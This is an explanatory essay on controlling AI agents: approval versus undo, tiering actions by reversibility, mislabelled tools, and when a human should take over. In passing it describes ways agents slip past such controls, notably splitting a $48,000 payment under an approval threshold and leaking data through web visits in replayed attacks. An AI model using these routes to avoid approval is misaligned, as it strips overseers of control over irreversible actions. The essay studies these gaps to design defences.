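In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) gives the rule that an investor should commit to an irreversible project only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of the information that waiting would bring. Deferring the archive's deletion costs $100 and brings information worth $705, so the firm should wait.

In cyber defence, the cost of waiting for human approval can rise by the minute. Suppose a security agent suspects that an intruder is copying customer records from a server, which would cost the firm $2,000 a minute. A reviewer needs four minutes to check the alarm, so waiting costs $8,000 if the attack is real. Disconnecting the server costs $3,000 if there is no attack. If the reviewer always judges correctly, the agent should disconnect the server at once whenever the chance of a real attack exceeds 27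 per cent.

This fits the theory of option value. The firm can reconnect a server but cannot recover records that an intruder has copied, so doing nothing is the irreversible choice. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual paper on AI in software security, proposes that an accountable person approve a whole class of such actions beforehand. The agent may then act at machine speed within set bounds, provided the firm can reverse the action soon enough. Actions outside those bounds wait for approval, and if one cannot wait, the agent may not take it.

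### When a person should take back control

Approval and undo apply to single actions. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) ask when, during a longer project, a reliable but expensive person should take over from a cheaper AI, and when that person should hand the work back.

Their model has two modes. In one, a person directs the work with the AI's help and decides how much effort to put into checking. In the other, the AI works alone. It can make two kinds of mistake, a false claim about the project or an invalid action, and each makes further mistakes more likely for a while:

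incident rate = baseline + (1 − checking effort) × fading effect of past incidents

With an effort of 1, checking stops mistakes from causing others but leaves the baseline unchanged. The supervisor chooses the work, the checking effort and the rate of handovers to maximise:

final quality + progress on the way − operating and checking costs − penalty for instability − cost of handovers

A reinforcement-learning program learned a policy by trial and error in a simulator. Higher scores are better, and the units have no meaning outside the model.

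| Policy | AI starts | Person starts |
|---|---|---|
| AI throughout | −98.1 | |
| Person throughout | | −96.0 |
| Learned switching with a memory of when incidents occurred | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned switching without that memory | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Approximate best policy with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |

Switching beat both fixed arrangements, but only the version with the memory did so from both starting points. When the AI started in control, the person was in control 46 per cent of the time. This share fell to 1 per cent when the effect of past incidents was halved, and rose to 74 per cent when it was increased by half. Raising the fixed cost of human control by a quarter cut the share from 46 to 14 per cent, and incidents rose from 5.4 to 6.2 per run.

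All these results come from simulation, and Yan and colleagues assumed the effect of checking instead of measuring it. They used real records only to test whether past incidents help predict later ones. Past incidents improved predictions in 78 coding sessions with 52 incidents and in a larger set of test runs. Yan and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, partly because the labels for the coding incidents are provisional.

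The model also assumes that the supervisor learns of every incident immediately. Even so, if the simulated project lasted an eight-hour day, the fastest handover would take 15 minutes on average, which is too slow to stop a payment. A firm could still use the policy as a guide to adjusting supervision over a day. For example, a firm that normally samples a tenth of payments could check all of them after two errors in quick succession, then return to sampling after a quiet period. The simulation cannot show how long that period should be for a real firm.

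### Sorting actions into tiers

Because the cheapest control depends on the action, several proposals sort actions first. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) considers it impossible for people to approve each step of a long chain, and recommends matching oversight to risk, reversibility and sensitivity. For the invoice firm, three questions lead to the following tiers:

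| Can the firm undo it? | How large is the harm? | Is there time for review? | Control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Bearable | Not needed | Undo and sampling | Mark an invoice as paid |
| No | Small | No | Spending cap | Pay $80 instantly |
| No | Moderate | A little | Delay with an automatic check | Email a supplier about a price |
| No | Large | Yes | Approval | Pay $48,000 to a new account |
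| No | Large | No | Keep it away from the agent | Send payroll data to an outsider who says it is urgent |

The hypothetical costs allow a rough comparison. Suppose 1,000 tool calls consist of 700 harmless lookups, 200 reversible changes, 95 irreversible actions that fit under the cap and five that do not. Requiring approval for every call would cost $9,500. Sorting the calls and using the cheapest suitable control for each would cost $1,365, about a seventh as much.

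But the three questions miss some risks. Creating another agent or raising a spending cap may be easy to reverse and do no immediate harm, but it changes what later actions can do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* therefore puts creating further agents at the top of its twelve classes of action. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* always leaves changes to an agent's limits to a person. Its criteria also include whether an independent check exists and whether an attacker could shape the agent's inputs. The paper reports no experiment. It lets each firm decide what counts as "high" harm, so two firms could classify the same action differently.

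*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns that coarse tiers block safe actions, while very fine tiers are a burden to maintain.

### Labels that turn out to be wrong

In the example, undo stays cheaper than approval on average until about 35 per cent of the actions labelled reversible turn out to be irreversible. Even below that rate, one mislabelled action on a valuable database could ruin the firm.

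Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, compared two sets of labels for 481 tools. One set came from hints, such as "read-only" or "destructive", that a tool's maker can attach under the Model Context Protocol. The other came from their own register. The labels differed for 118 tools. Relying on the hints would have let 20 tools run without the approval that the register required. The register is only a draft, though. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148 tools with AI suggestions, he agreed with the register on 75 and rated nearly all the others as harder to undo than the register did.

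They also tested undoing an agent's change after a colleague had edited the same file. Restoring an earlier copy of the file erased the colleague's edit in all eight such tests. A merge program kept the colleague's edit in all eight. It removed the agent's change in the four tests where the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the other four for a person to resolve.

A firm can reduce the damage from wrong labels by testing whether each undo still works after later changes, and by treating unknown tools as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi's program does. The second rule causes more approval requests until somebody has examined the tool. A cap is a useful backstop because it limits the loss even if the label is wrong.

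### Small actions that add up

An agent that needs approval for payments above $5,000 could pay a $48,000 invoice without approval by splitting it into ten payments of $4,800. *The Interposition Problem* (Valente, 2026) describes the same weakness in alerts that check one event at a time. Many minor actions can shift decisions from the user to the agent without triggering an alert.

Errors can also build on one another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes this in a conceptual cost model, which the book does not estimate from data:

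cost per action = review cost × (1 − a) + harm × a × (1 + β × a)

Here a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, harm is the expected harm from one such action, and β measures how strongly unreviewed errors spread. If errors do not spread, the cheapest policy is to review every action when harm exceeds the cost of a review, and none otherwise. If a review costs $5, harm is $1.50 and β is 1.5, the cheapest policy leaves 78 per cent of actions unreviewed. Reviewing the other 22 per cent is worthwhile because it limits the spread of errors, even though each review costs more than the expected harm from a single action.

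An organisation can answer this objection by sorting totals and sequences as well as single actions. A daily cap for each supplier would stop the split invoice. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests the program coordinating several agents should request a human review when costs accumulate or the pattern of actions looks unusual.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that, after an agent had read data, required approval for any call that could send data to an unapproved destination. They applied it to recordings of earlier tests that included attacks. It would have paused the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could trace to a particular call, compared with 18 for a rule that required approval for every change but not for reading. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it added only nine approval requests to 1,895. The whole improvement came from treating web visits as a possible way to leak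 data. A replay also cannot show what an agent would have tried after the pause.

### Cheap undo and careless work

People may take less care if they know they can reverse a mistake. In the example, the error rate would have to rise from 0.1 to about 0.66 per cent for undo to cost as much as approval did at the original rate. But at the higher rate, errors that nobody can repair would also rise, from one in 20,000 actions to about one in 3,000.

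A firm can detect this by counting reversals. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends widening an agent's authority for one class of action at a time and keeping a separate record for each class. If reviewers approve more proposals unchanged while the firm reverses more of them afterwards, the agent should not get more freedom. The approval rate alone would not reveal the problem. If a clerk corrects the same wrong tax code on every invoice and then approves it, the approval rate is 100 per cent, but the agent would repeat the error if it worked alone.
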